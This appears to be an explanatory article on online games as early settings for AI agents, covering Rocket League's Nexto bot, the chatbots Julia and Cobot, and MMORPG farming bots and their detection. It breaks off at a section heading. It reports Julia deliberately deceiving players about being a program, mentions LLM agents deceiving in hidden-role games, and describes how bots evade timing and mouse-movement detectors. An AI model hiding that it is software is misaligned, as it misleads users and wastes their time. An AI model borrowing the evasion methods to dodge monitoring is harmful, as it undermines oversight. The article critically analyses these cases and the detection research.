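# Online games as early deployment settings for interactive AI agents

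## Online games, their software players and what counts as deployment

Online games are video games that people play with or against one another over a network. Software has taken part in them almost from the start. In the 1980s and 1990s, players of text-only multi-user dungeons (MUDs) wrote scripts that explored and gathered for them. Today some programs play whole games unaided, and others hold conversations with players. All of these are *agents*, meaning software that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a human directing each step. Online games were among the first public places where ordinary people met agents in large numbers, competed with them and sometimes mistook them for humans. That history is relevant to questions researchers now ask about AI agents in general: whether they manipulate people, whether people grow attached to them, what they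 do that nobody planned, and whether games are a safe place to study these behaviors.

### How an online game works

An online game uses two kinds of program. The *client* runs on the player's machine, draws the picture, and collects key presses and mouse movements. The *server* keeps the official state of the game and belongs to the *operator*, the company or group that runs the game and sets its rules. Each client sends its player's input to the server, which sends back enough data for every client to keep its own copy of the game world up to date.

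Most of the trouble with cheating programs comes from this arrangement. The server receives inputs but cannot observe who or what produced them. A program on the player's machine can read the screen or the client's memory, send clicks, and look to the server much like a person. Operators respond with *anti-cheat*, software and procedures that prevent or detect forbidden play, on the client, on the server or both. Every detector makes mistakes, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of honest players it wrongly flags. In a big game, even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose a game has a million honest players and a thousand cheaters, and a detector catches every cheater at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags two thousand accounts, and half of them belong to honest players.

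Many games consist of short matches among strangers. *Matchmaking* decides who plays whom, usually from a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, so that people meet opponents of about their own strength. In Rocket League, Psyonix's game of football played with flying cars, a match takes about five minutes, and the rating is most of what a player keeps afterwards. Players learn little about an opponent beyond a name and a rating, so the opponent could easily be a program.

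Other games never end because they take place in a *persistent world*, which the server keeps in place when a player logs off and other people go on changing. The best-known type is the *massively multiplayer online role-playing game* (MMORPG), in which thousands of players share a world. EVE Online, a space simulation, has kept its players in a single universe since it opened in 2003. In the Google DeepMind article *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) describe its economy as having real supply and demand and trade networks that span thousands of star systems.

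Many online game worlds have their own currencies. Players earn the currency slowly, through repetitive work, and some prefer to buy it with real money. Operators commonly forbid this trade, but it continues on black markets. A program that can gather currency all night therefore earns its owner an income. *The history of bots in games*, an outline by the anti-cheat software seller Denuvo, dates the growth of this business to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Ultima Online and World of Warcraft attracted many players.

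### Who runs the agent, and who knows

A *bot* is a program that takes a player's place in a game. A *non-player character* (NPC) is a character that the game presents as its own, such as a shopkeeper or a monster. Cheaters and game operators can both run bots. Who controls an agent and what human players have been told about it matter more to those players than whether it is called a bot.

| Kind of agent | Who controls it | What players know |
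|---|---|---|
| Player-run bot | A player, against the operator's rules | Nothing; it plays under an ordinary account name |
| Operator-run bot | The operator, which uses it as an opponent or teammate | Varies from a clear label to nothing at all |
| NPC | The operator | That it is a character, though perhaps not what software produces its lines |
| Companion | The company that offers it, sometimes the game's operator | Usually that it is an AI, in a design that invites them to treat it as a friend |
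| Research agent | A laboratory or university, with or without the operator's help | Anything from full consent to nothing until publication |

*Disclosure* means telling people that they are dealing with software, and it can be more or less specific. An operator can label each bot when a player meets it, or mention bots only in general terms in a document that few players open. Both count as disclosure, but only the first tells players which participants are bots. An operator may well prefer the vaguer kind, since a beginner probably enjoys a win more when the loser seems to be human. The shooting game PUBG, for example, put weak bots among players' human opponents.

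The categories overlap. SIMA 2, a research agent from Google DeepMind, plays games by viewing the screen and using ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. Moufarek and Bolton call it an "interactive companion", by which they seem to mean a teammate that can talk. In the table, *companion* has the narrower meaning of an AI character designed to maintain a personal relationship with its user. Some agents fit no row in the table. Aura Guidance, a helper for new players in EVE Online, uses Google's Gemini models to pass on answers that experienced players once gave to beginners. It is not a bot, because it doesn't take a player's place in the game, and it is hardly a character.

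### How the agents choose their actions

A *scripted* agent follows rules written by a programmer. Denuvo describes a fishing bot for World of Warcraft from the mid-2000s that checked the colour of the pixels around the float and clicked when a bite changed them. Older scripts for text worlds searched each room's description for keywords, such as exits and items, and built a map from them so that the user could retrace the route. Early versions of the *aimbot*, a program that aims a player's weapon automatically in a shooting game, needed little more than a basic routine for locking on to an opponent. Scripts need few resources, and anyone with the code can work out what they will do. However, they fail in situations the programmer didn't plan for, so redrawing the float might have been enough to break the fishing bot.

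*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. The programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the method to the training. The difficulty is that success is rare: a program that drives at random in Rocket League hardly ever scores, so a reward for goals alone teaches it very little. Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues (2023), in *Lucy-SKG*, a paper on a bot of that name, use a standard remedy called reward shaping, which adds a bonus to the ordinary reward after every action:

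$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the situation before the action, $s'$ is the situation after it, $\Phi$ is a score for how promising a situation is, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let $\Phi$ be the ball's closeness to the opposing goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99. Moving the ball from 0.4 to 0.5 then earns 0.095, and letting it roll back loses 0.104, so the agent gains nothing by moving it back and forth. Choosing the rewards still takes judgment. Moschopoulos and colleagues point out that one existing reward, for speed towards the ball, is weak because a car rushing at the ball may knock it towards its own goal. Training produces a neural network that turns each situation into an action but contains no readable list of rules.

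A *large language model* (LLM) is trained on text and produces language. To act in a game, it needs help from ordinary code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the *harness* and defines an LLM agent as the model plus the harness. The harness describes the current situation in a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts an action from the reply, carries it out, and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop runs until the agent has finished the task. An action can be a line of dialogue, a key press or a whole program. In October 2026, *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) reported that four LLM agents had killed the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in the building game Minecraft, while sharing tips, threats and mistakes among themselves. They took 27 hours, wrote 2,783 programs and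 died 605 times on the Easy setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. A language model has general knowledge from its training text, so it can attempt a game without first playing huge numbers of practice matches. However, every decision costs money, and killing the dragon cost an estimated $520 in charges for the model's use.

### What separates deployment from a benchmark

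A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets researchers compare agents. A *testbed* is any environment that people use to learn how an agent behaves before it acts where mistakes do more harm. Deployment, unlike either, involves people who did not sign up for an experiment, and the agent's effects on them can outlast the session. Some of them are adversaries who study the agent and adapt to it. Someone usually hopes to make money from the deployment too, which affects how the agent behaves and how much its owner discloses.

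Nexto, a Rocket League bot, falls on both sides of this line. Volunteers trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated matches that ran much faster than real ones. According to their GitHub project page, *Necto*, it ranks in roughly the top 0.12% of players at one against one. The volunteers offered it for offline play, so anyone could download it and choose to play against it. Researchers have also used it as a benchmark. Moschopoulos and colleagues tested Lucy-SKG against Nexto and reported constant winning streaks for Lucy-SKG.

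Then somebody wrote tools without the restrictions that had kept such bots offline, and cheaters began to enter Nexto in ranked matches, which affect players' ratings. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Bots Used for Cheating in Rocket League Competitive Matches* (2023) dates this to January 2023. Neither Nexto's opponents nor its teammates had chosen to play with it. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* discusses a clip from a player whom matchmaking had put on the same team as a suspected bot. Players could exploit Nexto's poor kickoffs, but the operator adapted more slowly. Rocket League (2026) announced on 28 April 2026 that online play on PC now required an anti-cheat program, which cancels a match when it detects a violation and leaves all players' ratings unchanged. Some people also made money from bots. Denuvo reproduces a forum advertisement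 for a Rocket League bot that the seller described as undetected. A win rate against Lucy-SKG would not have predicted the cheating, the trade in bots, or how players and the operator responded.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general. It warns that benchmark performance alone "does not reliably predict real-world behaviour", and that understanding the risk requires examining real deployments, including how different users interact with the system. Simulated people are an imperfect substitute for real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested them on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer whom an agent must serve. The results varied with the model chosen to play the customer, and the simulation gave inaccurate estimates of task difficulty and showed demographic biases. The study used one benchmark and a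 single agent model, GPT-4o, which is now old, so the size of the error for current agents is unknown. Simulated players also have no rating to lose and no friends to complain to, and a better language model would not obviously change that.

The difference between a testbed and a deployment is one of degree. Google DeepMind's research in EVE Online starts on an offline copy, "separate from live players", which makes it a testbed. The next planned stage is a related game where people and agents can mix, and Moufarek and Bolton would consider live play in EVE Online itself only once the agents' capabilities are mature. Even a full deployment in a game leaves open the question of *external validity*, which is how far a finding in one setting holds in another. For example, people who readily lie to win a match may deal quite differently with an agent at work.

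### Manipulation, attachment and emergent behaviour

*Manipulation* is steering a person's choices by misleading them or bypassing their judgement. It is harder to identify in games because many of them involve deceit. People who play a bluffing game accept that others may lie about their cards, but not about whether an opponent is human, still less to keep them spending. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, cite LLM agents that deceive, persuade and form alliances in Werewolf and Avalon, two party games of hidden roles. Because the rules of those games call for deceit, this behaviour is good evidence of the agents' ability but much weaker evidence that they would manipulate people elsewhere.

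*Attachment* is a person's emotional bond with a character or agent they would miss. People's behavior when an agent changes or disappears is better evidence of attachment than long hours of use. Long hours do not establish it, because people also spend them on things they would readily give up. Some of the better evidence comes from users of AI companions.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that arises from interaction or training without the designers having specified it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of LLM agents in a virtual village that organised a Valentine's Day party. Nexto's weak kickoff is a more modest example. According to PC Gamer, Aech, one of the developers of the toolkit behind Nexto, explained that several bots had learned to take kickoffs well early in training, then almost always lost the skill as the rest of their play improved. Outsiders often don't know what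 the designers of a commercial agent specified, so they can't tell whether its behaviour is emergent.

### Four questions for every case

A farming bot and a companion have almost nothing in common as software, but the same four questions apply to both. The first is what someone deployed, which includes the setting and the limits as well as the program, since Nexto was the same network offline and in ranked play. The second is who knew about it. Players, the operator and the developer can each know different things, and one player may know while another does not. The third is how the agent behaved and how people responded. The fourth is how strong the evidence is. Server records and controlled experiments are stronger evidence than a company's summary of them, which is usually stronger than a player's suspicion.

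Nexto was certainly used to cheat, but it is unclear how widely. Players posted video of the cheating, Gizmodo reported more than a week of complaints, and Psyonix acknowledged the problem. Psyonix told PC Gamer that "a small number of players" were using the bot, while Moschopoulos and colleagues wrote that it was "widely used" in ranked games. Neither gave a count. Psyonix had the server records but also a reason to play the problem down, and the researchers offered no data to support their description. The OECD entry does not settle the question, because its text is a machine-written summary of reports by others.

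## Julia and Cobot, conversational agents in text worlds

Julia talked to players of text-only worlds in the early 1990s, and Cobot did the same around 2000. Long extracts from both agents' logs are in print. Some people in Julia's logs took it for a woman, and at least one missed it when it was offline. Some players objected to Cobot's records of who did what to whom.

### How Julia worked

TinyMUD was a kind of MUD on which various groups ran their own worlds. Players typed commands to move between rooms, talk, gesture and build, and they saw everything as lines of text. Some of these worlds had no quests or monsters, so people came mainly to socialize and build. New rooms and objects cost pennies, the in-game currency, which kept the database from outgrowing the disk.

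Michael Mauldin, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, put Julia online in January 1990. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993), written at the MIT Media Lab, gives the fullest account of the program and the people who met it. Julia ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected by telnet, the same plain-text link that human players used. Like them, it had a name and a description, and it received the same text.

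Most of the time Julia walked from room to room and recorded the exits. When Foner asked, it had visited 1,605 rooms in a world called Time Traveller. A player who asked how to reach the electronics den got a list of exits to take in order: "south, 7, airlock, 9, up, down". Julia had to explore in advance because it paused for a second or two between moves to limit the load on the server, and nobody would have waited while it searched for a route.

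Julia also carried notes. It regularly checked the list of connected players, and when a note's recipient appeared, it usually walked to their room and delivered it. At one point it held 144 messages for 98 players. For each player it stored a description, when it last saw them, some remarks and any gifts of money. It gave pennies to players who asked, once they had been around for an hour or so. If someone "killed" its character, it ignored them for days unless they paid about a hundred pennies.

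Julia conversed by simple pattern matching. Mauldin listed things that players were likely to type and grouped the phrases that called for the same kind of answer. Julia's code was secret, but Foner printed a routine it shared with Colin, a related program that was freely available. One of the routine's patterns is `*are*you*robot*`, in which each asterisk stands for any run of characters, so it matches both "Are you a robot?" and "are you really some kind of robot?" Twenty-four such patterns led to one small set of evasive replies, from which the program picked more or less at random. The program did not analyze grammar, so "are you a programmer?" would also match one of the patterns.

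When a player's message matched none of its patterns, Julia often brought up ice hockey or gave an excuse a person might give, such as "Could you say that again, it scrolled off my screen." When Foner once offered it cake with glass shards, it replied, "Yes thank you, I adore cake." Unlike the language models behind today's talking game characters, Julia composed almost nothing, and its lines came from Mauldin, its records or other players.

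### Who took Julia for a person

Mauldin told Quittner, a columnist for TIME, that he had built Julia to stage a Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for human in typed conversation. He also entered Julia in the Loebner competition, a contest of this kind, and gave it a "contest mode". When asked its age, Julia answered two years and six months in ordinary play, but 21 years and six months in contest mode.

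Even in ordinary play, Julia's answers about itself were inconsistent. Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student in Foner's group who knew that Julia was a program, asked whether it was human, and it replied, "Is the Pope Polish?" When she asked whether it was a computer, it acted offended. Yet it reported its memory use in bytes to anyone who asked, and it gave Foner Mauldin's nickname after he asked four times who had written it. Those questions would mostly occur to people who already suspected that Julia was a program.

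Julia had a female persona in worlds full of young men, and a large share of its code dealt with detecting and deflecting passes. Its best-known suitor, a player Mauldin called Barry, pursued it for 13 days in July 1992. In Quittner's column, Mauldin said that the man took the program's brush-offs for coyness. The log in Foner's study, however, shows Barry asking how Julia answered so fast on the second day it covers. On 20 July he asked whether it was "real or memorex", after the brand of recording tape, and Julia replied, "I'm as real as you are, barry." The next day he first guessed that it was real, then gave up and wrote, "you are fake aren't you", to which Julia replied, "That's what I can't tell you." By 22 July he was asking other players, one of whom told him that it was all macros.

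Barry was therefore unsure for much of the 13 days, but he kept flirting. Mauldin chose this log and cut about half of it, so it can't show how common such cases were, though he said that "Julia gets a lot of this kind of" attention. He said he had not adjusted the program's replies to suit Barry. Foner was not sure "whether Julia passed a Turing test here or Barry failed one."

Lara, a newcomer to another text world, made a different mistake. When Foner first interviewed her, she thought Julia was a dull hockey fan who, strangely, had never heard of the Stanley Cup. She had wondered whether Julia had a condition such as Down's syndrome, and had started to avoid her. In a later chat, the questions began to repeat after five or ten minutes, and Lara realized that Julia was a program. Another player confirmed it. Foner had been careful not to give this away, but the interview may have made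 Lara suspicious. She reported some fright, excitement and sympathy. She also wrote that she would want to know whether she was talking to a real person, because she wouldn't try to befriend a program.

Experienced players were harder to fool. About half the people Kozierok met in her first two or three hours with Julia warned her that it was artificial. Regulars also watched for the "'bot spot", the position of whoever had been connected longest, since bots usually reconnected first after a server crash. This test sometimes pointed to a human. In one world the spot belonged to a friend of Foner's, whose software had reconnected him ten seconds before the actual bot. Other players thus disclosed much of what Julia withheld in its replies, but only to people who happened to meet them.

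Knowing that Julia was a program did not rule out attachment to her. Linda Julien, a programmer and veteran player, told Foner during a long maintenance break, "You know, I really miss her." He compared her reaction to the feelings people have for humans and pets. Foner himself once stayed away from Time Traveller because Julia was offline, but his reason was practical, since he would have had to draw maps or bother strangers for directions. Julien's remark looks more like the attachment that AI companions are now designed to invite, but it is only one person's remark.

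### Foner on trust and disclosure

Foner argued that anyone who hands a task to an agent risks the agent getting it wrong, and that the right amount of trust depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a text world, mistakes do little harm. Julia often misread sentences, but the errors were usually obvious, and Foner never knew it to give wrong directions except where its map might have been slightly out of date.

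Julia deliberately misled people about being a program, but Foner did not think this very serious. He wrote that the risk disappeared once a person found out, and that the vast majority of those who did were not particularly distressed. He also thought Julia's human manner made her more useful, because it encouraged people to try questions they would never have looked up in a manual. He acknowledged that Lara's case was a counterexample, since she took Julia for a boring hockey fan and had no reason to ask her for maps or messages. He concluded that designers would have to ask whether a program behaves properly in its social setting and whether it distresses people.

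His reassurance about deception is the weakest part of the study. He gave no count behind "vast majority", and the people he described in detail were mostly colleagues, acquaintances and referrals. Even people who found out had already lost time. In *Ethics for Bots*, Mowbray (2002), a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, names hurt feelings and wasted time as the harms of such mistakes, and suggests that a bot perhaps should not dodge the question of whether it is human. Mowbray had seen another case in a text world called Little Italy. A man's friends told him that a bot named Gnagna was a girl who fancied him. He decided that she was encrypting her remarks, and asked Mowbray how to decode them. Because his friends had deceived him, an honest answer from the bot would have helped only if he had thought to ask whether it was human.

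### Cobot's social statistics

LambdaMOO, a text world created by Pavel Curtis of the research laboratory Xerox PARC, launched in beta in October 1990, according to *50 Years of Text Games*. A MOO is a MUD with a built-in programming language, which LambdaMOO's players used to create the rooms and objects of a large mansion. They also wrote *verbs*, commands for social actions, which made social interactions easy for a program to count. Typing "comfort buster", for example, showed everyone in the room that the player was comforting Buster.

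Charles Isbell and colleagues at AT&T Labs built Cobot to count interactions between players in the text world LambdaMOO. It connected as an ordinary user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. It logged 2.9 million events there in about a year (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*). Cobot counted the verbs each player used and received, and also kept counts for each pair of players it saw interact.

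Players could ask Cobot who acted like them. To answer, it treated each player's verb counts as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine of the angle between two lists:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A similarity score of 1 means that two players use verbs in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have no verbs in common. Suppose one player speaks 90 times and hugs 10 times, while another speaks 80 times and pokes 20 times. Their similarity is 0.96 because both mostly talk, but it falls to 0 if speech is excluded. Cobot therefore reported scores with and without the common speech verbs. Isbell's character, HFh, scored 95.9% with a player called Buster, but only 58.3% without those verbs.

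At first Cobot did little except answer one or two questions about why it was there, and players directed about three of every 1,000 events in the room at it. After collecting statistics on players' interactions for a month, its makers let players see them, and the figure rose to more than 50, over twice that of the next most popular resident. A player called Gabaldon learned that Sparklebug ranked seventh on his list of "playmates" while he was nineteenth on hers, and told her, "You don't like me nearly as much as I seem to like you." Others competed to be the most hugged, or to climb Cobot's own list of playmates. The makers saw how the statistics affected conversation and added features, such as relative rankings, to encourage it.

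The large jump from three to 50 does not measure affection. Cobot's playmates were the players who interacted with it most, so anyone who wanted to rank higher had a reason to keep typing to it. Attention to HFh also jumped suddenly, because players went to Isbell with questions and feature requests.

The makers then added conversation, starting with canned replies. When those lost their appeal, they let Cobot pick sentences from long documents by matching words a player had typed. The first document was the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Interaction rose steeply again, and one player complained that Cobot was turning into a communist. Its makers said that most of its remarks were complete non sequiturs, but players seemed to forget those and remember the apt ones. One guest told Isbell that they had once thought Cobot was a person.

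### Learning from reward and punishment

Cobot had mostly reacted to what others did until its makers used reinforcement learning to teach it when to act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise sport or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people it had never seen interact. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a phrase such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in. Players could respond by typing "reward" or "punish", and hugs and spanks counted as weaker feedback.

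Cobot learned a separate policy for each player, meaning a set of probabilities for the nine actions. The probabilities could vary with the situation, such as how busy the room was or whether someone had just started a roll call. When several players were present, Cobot mixed their policies. This design limited the influence of any single enthusiastic player. It also kept the learning problem small, which mattered because Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month.

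Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and players rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. The feedback came from 254 players, 218 of whom responded to 20 actions or fewer. The most active, User M, responded to 594. Cobot learned almost nothing about most players' preferences, and its policies for them stayed close to choosing each action an equal 11% of the time. But it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time for User M and social commentary 38% of the time for User S. When either was present, its behaviour in the room shifted towards that player's preferences. A few players' preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when they had become repetitive.

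Average reward normally rises as a reinforcement learner improves, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues suggest that players grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied players stopped giving feedback. Users M and S fit the second explanation, since both responded less often as Cobot came to match their preferences. But they may just as well have tired of training it, and we cannot tell which from the logs. We can use the logs to compare directly what each player rewarded with what Cobot then did. This comparison is good evidence that the method worked for a few committed trainers, but not that players as a whole liked the result.

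### The objections to Cobot

Isbell had prepared by spending several months in LambdaMOO as HFh, where he made friends, learned the etiquette and floated the idea of such an agent. Players still raised questions about privacy early on, some jokingly and others quite seriously. The project's first paper, also titled *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), lists the makers' precautions. Cobot recorded only what happened in its presence and did not repeat events word for word, whereas Julia had quoted players to anyone who asked. Cobot generally answered questions only about the person asking, and it whispered the answer unless that person wanted the room to hear.

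These limits were weaker than they sound, because a relationship involves two people. Gabaldon asked his question aloud, so everyone present heard where he stood on Sparklebug's list, and Cobot did not need her consent to answer. The 2006 paper also included a map of who interacted with whom, labeled with hundreds of character names. Strangers could not learn players' legal identities from these names, but friends who knew the players by them could still tell who they were.

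The 2006 paper describes a further protection, an opt-out command that removed a player from the statistics, although Cobot still replied if that player spoke to it. According to Mowbray, some players thought this did not go far enough. Mowbray argues that a bot collecting data on named individuals should aim for informed consent. An opt-out falls short of that because Cobot counted everyone who hadn't used the command, including newcomers. LambdaMOO's guests tended to arrive in a closet next to the Living Room.

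Players also complained about noise. Some flooded the room with Cobot's replies by repeatedly questioning it aloud. Its makers added a command that restricted it to whispers for a random period and let a group of regulars order it to ignore particular people. Other players objected to changes in the Living Room, and some female characters said that Cobot had attracted more young men. The makers answered that they could not separate Cobot's influence from other factors, or even tell whether the change had happened. Cobot's logs covered only the time when it was in the room, so the makers could not use them to settle the matter.

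## Farming bots in online role-playing games

Players run farming bots in MMORPGs to collect currency and items, either for their own characters or for sale. The bots kill monsters or mine ore for hours and, unlike Julia and Cobot, don't need other players to interact with. Because owners don't disclose their bots, operators and researchers have had to identify bot-controlled accounts by their behaviour.

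### What a bot earns

Designers of MMORPGs make progress slow on purpose. *You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016), whose first author worked at the Korean company NCSoft, reports that NCSoft designed Lineage so that a player needed three hours a day for three and a half years to reach the top rank. That is about 3,800 hours, much of it repetitive. Some players use a program to do the repetitive part, and others buy in-game currency with real money, which operators call real-money trading. *Battle of Botcraft* (Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues, 2009) gives the price of 1,000 pieces of World of Warcraft gold in July 2009 as $11.70.

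Many of the sellers are organized groups, known as gold farmers. *Server-side Bot Detection in Massive Multiplayer Online Games* cites estimates that up to 100,000 people in China did this work by hand, and notes that bots are even cheaper. A group's farming characters pass their earnings to a collector, and the group sells the currency outside the game. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in NCSoft's trade records, where many bots gave items to one central character. The bots owned less than ordinary players despite playing far longer.

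Each bot earns little. Lineage cost $25 a month, which was also the black-market price of about 6 million gold. No bot in the data earned more than 50,000 gold an hour, or about 21 cents, so even the best needed 120 hours a month to pay for its subscription. But the bots ran almost nonstop, averaging about 160 of the 168 hours in one week. Four such weeks at the top rate would bring in about $133. The owner has to pay for the subscription, machines and replacements for banned accounts out of that.

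Gold farmers make money by running many characters. On one Aion server, the gold-farming groups that Lee and colleagues detected in a month had 83 characters on average, and the largest had 590. The average group held currency worth about $42,000, and the richest held about $107,000. Lee and colleagues treat these holdings as a month's earnings, but a group may have gathered some of the currency earlier.

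Bot farming is most profitable on new servers, because hardly any players have game currency yet. On one new server, the black-market price of currency was at least ten times the usual level, and a large number of bots appeared that played less than 10 hours a week. At ten times the usual price, a bot breaks even after 12 hours a month instead of 120.

### Inflation and the other players

When a character kills a monster, the game usually creates new coins. Bots that kill monsters day and night therefore add to the money supply, and Mitterhofer and colleagues write that prices rise until honest players can no longer afford things. Bots that gather ore should lower its price, which hurts players who make a living from mining. Bots also occupy the best hunting grounds and sometimes kill players who come to use them.

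None of these studies measured how much of a game's inflation bots cause. Lee and colleagues note that some inflation is normal as a game ages, because total wealth keeps growing. They also cite an estimate by the economist Edward Castronova that bots cost World of Warcraft's operator, Blizzard, about $18 million a year in customer service, enforcement and lost revenue. Blizzard used his report as an exhibit in a lawsuit against a bot maker, which is a reason for some caution about the estimate. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reported that a crackdown had emptied once-crowded farming areas and stabilized parts of the game's economy, but it relied on players' reports and video makers' analyses.

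Bots also benefit some people who don't run them. Players who buy gold save hours of work, and the game's operator collects a subscription for every bot on a paid account. When the investment firm CVC bought RuneScape's operator, Jagex, in 2024, a source close to the firm told the Financial Times that the aim was "a sort of equilibrium of players and bots". PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* describes the players' reaction. Jagex quickly disowned the remark and said it had banned 7 million bots the year before.

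### How many accounts operators ban

Jagex banned 4.29 million accounts in Old School RuneScape in 2025, nearly 12,000 a day, and another 135,000 in the main RuneScape game, according to *Player Support* (2025), its review of the year. The company also reports removing 26.8 trillion gold from Old School RuneScape and 30.5 trillion from the main game. It attributes about 147,000 of the bans to real-money trading but does not say how many of the rest were for botting.

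A ban count is a poor measure of how many bots are playing. Farmers replace banned accounts, so one farmer can be responsible for hundreds of bans, and faster banning may just lead to more replacements. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (July 2026) lists automated account creation as a separate offence and says that the game's security team often sees hundreds or thousands of such accounts. Jagex removed 1.5 million bots from RuneScape in one day in 2011 and thought it had removed 98% of the game's bots. PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* also gives Jagex's estimate that farmers were creating 100,000 to 200,000 bot accounts every day. At that rate, they could have replaced all the banned accounts within about two weeks if the new defences had not stopped them.

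Jagex also reports a "false positive ban rate" of less than 1% but does not say what it is a percentage of. If it is the share of all bans that were mistakes, up to 44,000 people could have wrongly lost accounts in 2025. If it is the share of the 89,000 appeals processed since September, the number is below 900. Neither is the usual false-positive rate, which would be the share of legitimate players who were banned.

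Other operators' figures are smaller or missing. Kerr (2021) reported that Square Enix closed 5,851 Final Fantasy XIV accounts in one week of 2021 for real-money trading, advertising it or related offences. NCSoft restricted Aion 2 accounts for botting and gold farming on 10 October 2026, within about a week of the game's commercial launch, but gave no number, according to GamerHeadlines' *AION 2 Account Restrictions For Botting And RMT* (2026). The timing fits the high price of gold on new servers. Players of the test version of World of Warcraft: Forever were buying gold that month, even though Blizzard was going to erase all progress before release. Blizzard now freezes trade and mail on suspected accounts while it investigates, and warned that there "may be false positives" at first, according to GamesRadar+'s news story *World of Warcraft* (14 October).

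### Timing, routes and mouse movements

Operators at first relied on game masters, employees who patrolled the game and spoke to suspicious characters to see whether anyone answered. Jason Hall, a former World of Warcraft developer, has described a quicker method in which developers put a rock on a route that bots used, teleported to it and banned whoever was stuck there. Later bots walked around such obstacles, according to *Ex-World Of Warcraft Developer Offers Insight*. Neither method suits a game with millions of accounts, and honest players may resent being questioned.

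In *Identifying MMORPG Bots* (2009), Chen, Jiang and colleagues looked instead at the timing of the messages players' computers send to the server. They recorded 206 hours of Ragnarok Online traffic from four people and two bot programs. One bot, Kore, ran on a timer, so it sent most of its messages at intervals that were multiples of a sixteenth of a second. People's intervals were much more irregular. Bots also tended to react in step with the server's regular updates, which made their traffic less bursty than a person's. People sent fewer commands when the connection slowed down, but Kore did not.

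A cautious rule, which flagged a player as a bot only if both the timing and burstiness tests did, flagged no human players and was right 90% of the time. A stricter rule, which flagged a player if either test did, missed fewer than 1% of bots and was right 95% of the time. However, only about 20 of the 206 hours came from people, and two of the four people seem to have co-written the study.

Bot makers can add random delays to evade timing-based detection. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, short delays blurred the sixteenth-of-a-second pattern but did not defeat the burstiness test. Delays that were mostly short and occasionally very long did defeat it, but the bot then took about four times as long to do the same work. Bot makers found an easier way to evade detection, apparently while solving a different problem. Game updates kept breaking bots that connected directly to the server,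 so newer ones operated the official client by sending it key presses and mouse clicks. The messages then came from the same program that honest players used, and Mitterhofer and colleagues argued that the timing method no longer worked.

Their own method used the routes that characters walk. A bot in World of Warcraft usually looped through a list of map points that its owner had recorded. The method turns a character's movements into a sequence of waypoints and calculates two averages. The first is the average number of times the character has walked each stretch between waypoints. If a bot walks a loop of 20 stretches ten times, its average is 10. The second is the average number of consecutive waypoints, counting from each point on the route, that also appear in the same order elsewhere on it.

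The researchers set up their own server and asked ten people to farm there for an evening, so that they would play as much like bots as possible. Both averages settled below 2 for the humans and kept rising for the bots. With the alarm threshold set at 5, the method detected both bot programs on all four test routes within 12 to 60 minutes and flagged none of the humans. But the test lasted only four hours, and someone who farms the same valley every night for a month may look more like a bot than these players did.

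A bot can avoid detection by walking a very long route only once, but someone has to record the route, which takes up time the bot was supposed to save. Routes shared online soon stop working if the game's operator downloads them too. Adding random steps disrupts the second average but hardly changes the first, and it makes the bot look stupid to other players.

Gianvecchio and colleagues used mouse and keyboard input to detect bots. They recorded 55 hours of World of Warcraft played by 30 people and 40 hours played by Glider, a commercial bot. Glider moved the mouse in a perfectly straight line 81.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for people. It finished every drag of the mouse within 0.3 seconds, while people took longer on more than 40% of theirs. A neural network classified actions in blocks of four, and a vote across nine blocks determined the result. This method correctly identified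 the bot 99.8% of the time, after about 40 seconds on average, with no false positives. Without retraining, the same network correctly identified a different bot in another game, Diablo 2, 86.4% of the time and did not flag any of five human players as bots.

Even if the 30 people had been a random sample of players, finding no false positives among them would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 10%. For the ten people in the route study, the limit is about 26%. Gianvecchio and colleagues also chose their final settings because these gave no false positives on the same recordings. This evidence alone does not justify banning accounts in a game where honest players far outnumber bots.

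The server depends on the client for mouse data, so a bot might try to block or falsify the report. The operator can refuse to let anyone play without sending the data, so the bot would have to imitate a human player's mouse movements. Replaying a person's recorded movements fails because monsters and other players don't move the same way each time. The researchers estimated that a bot would need more than 40 statistical models to reproduce the individual measurements, and more work to make the models fit together. A bot maker would have to do all this programming only once and could then sell the result to every customer, whereas the long pauses that fool a timing test reduce every bot's income for as long as it runs.

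### Self-similarity in Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul

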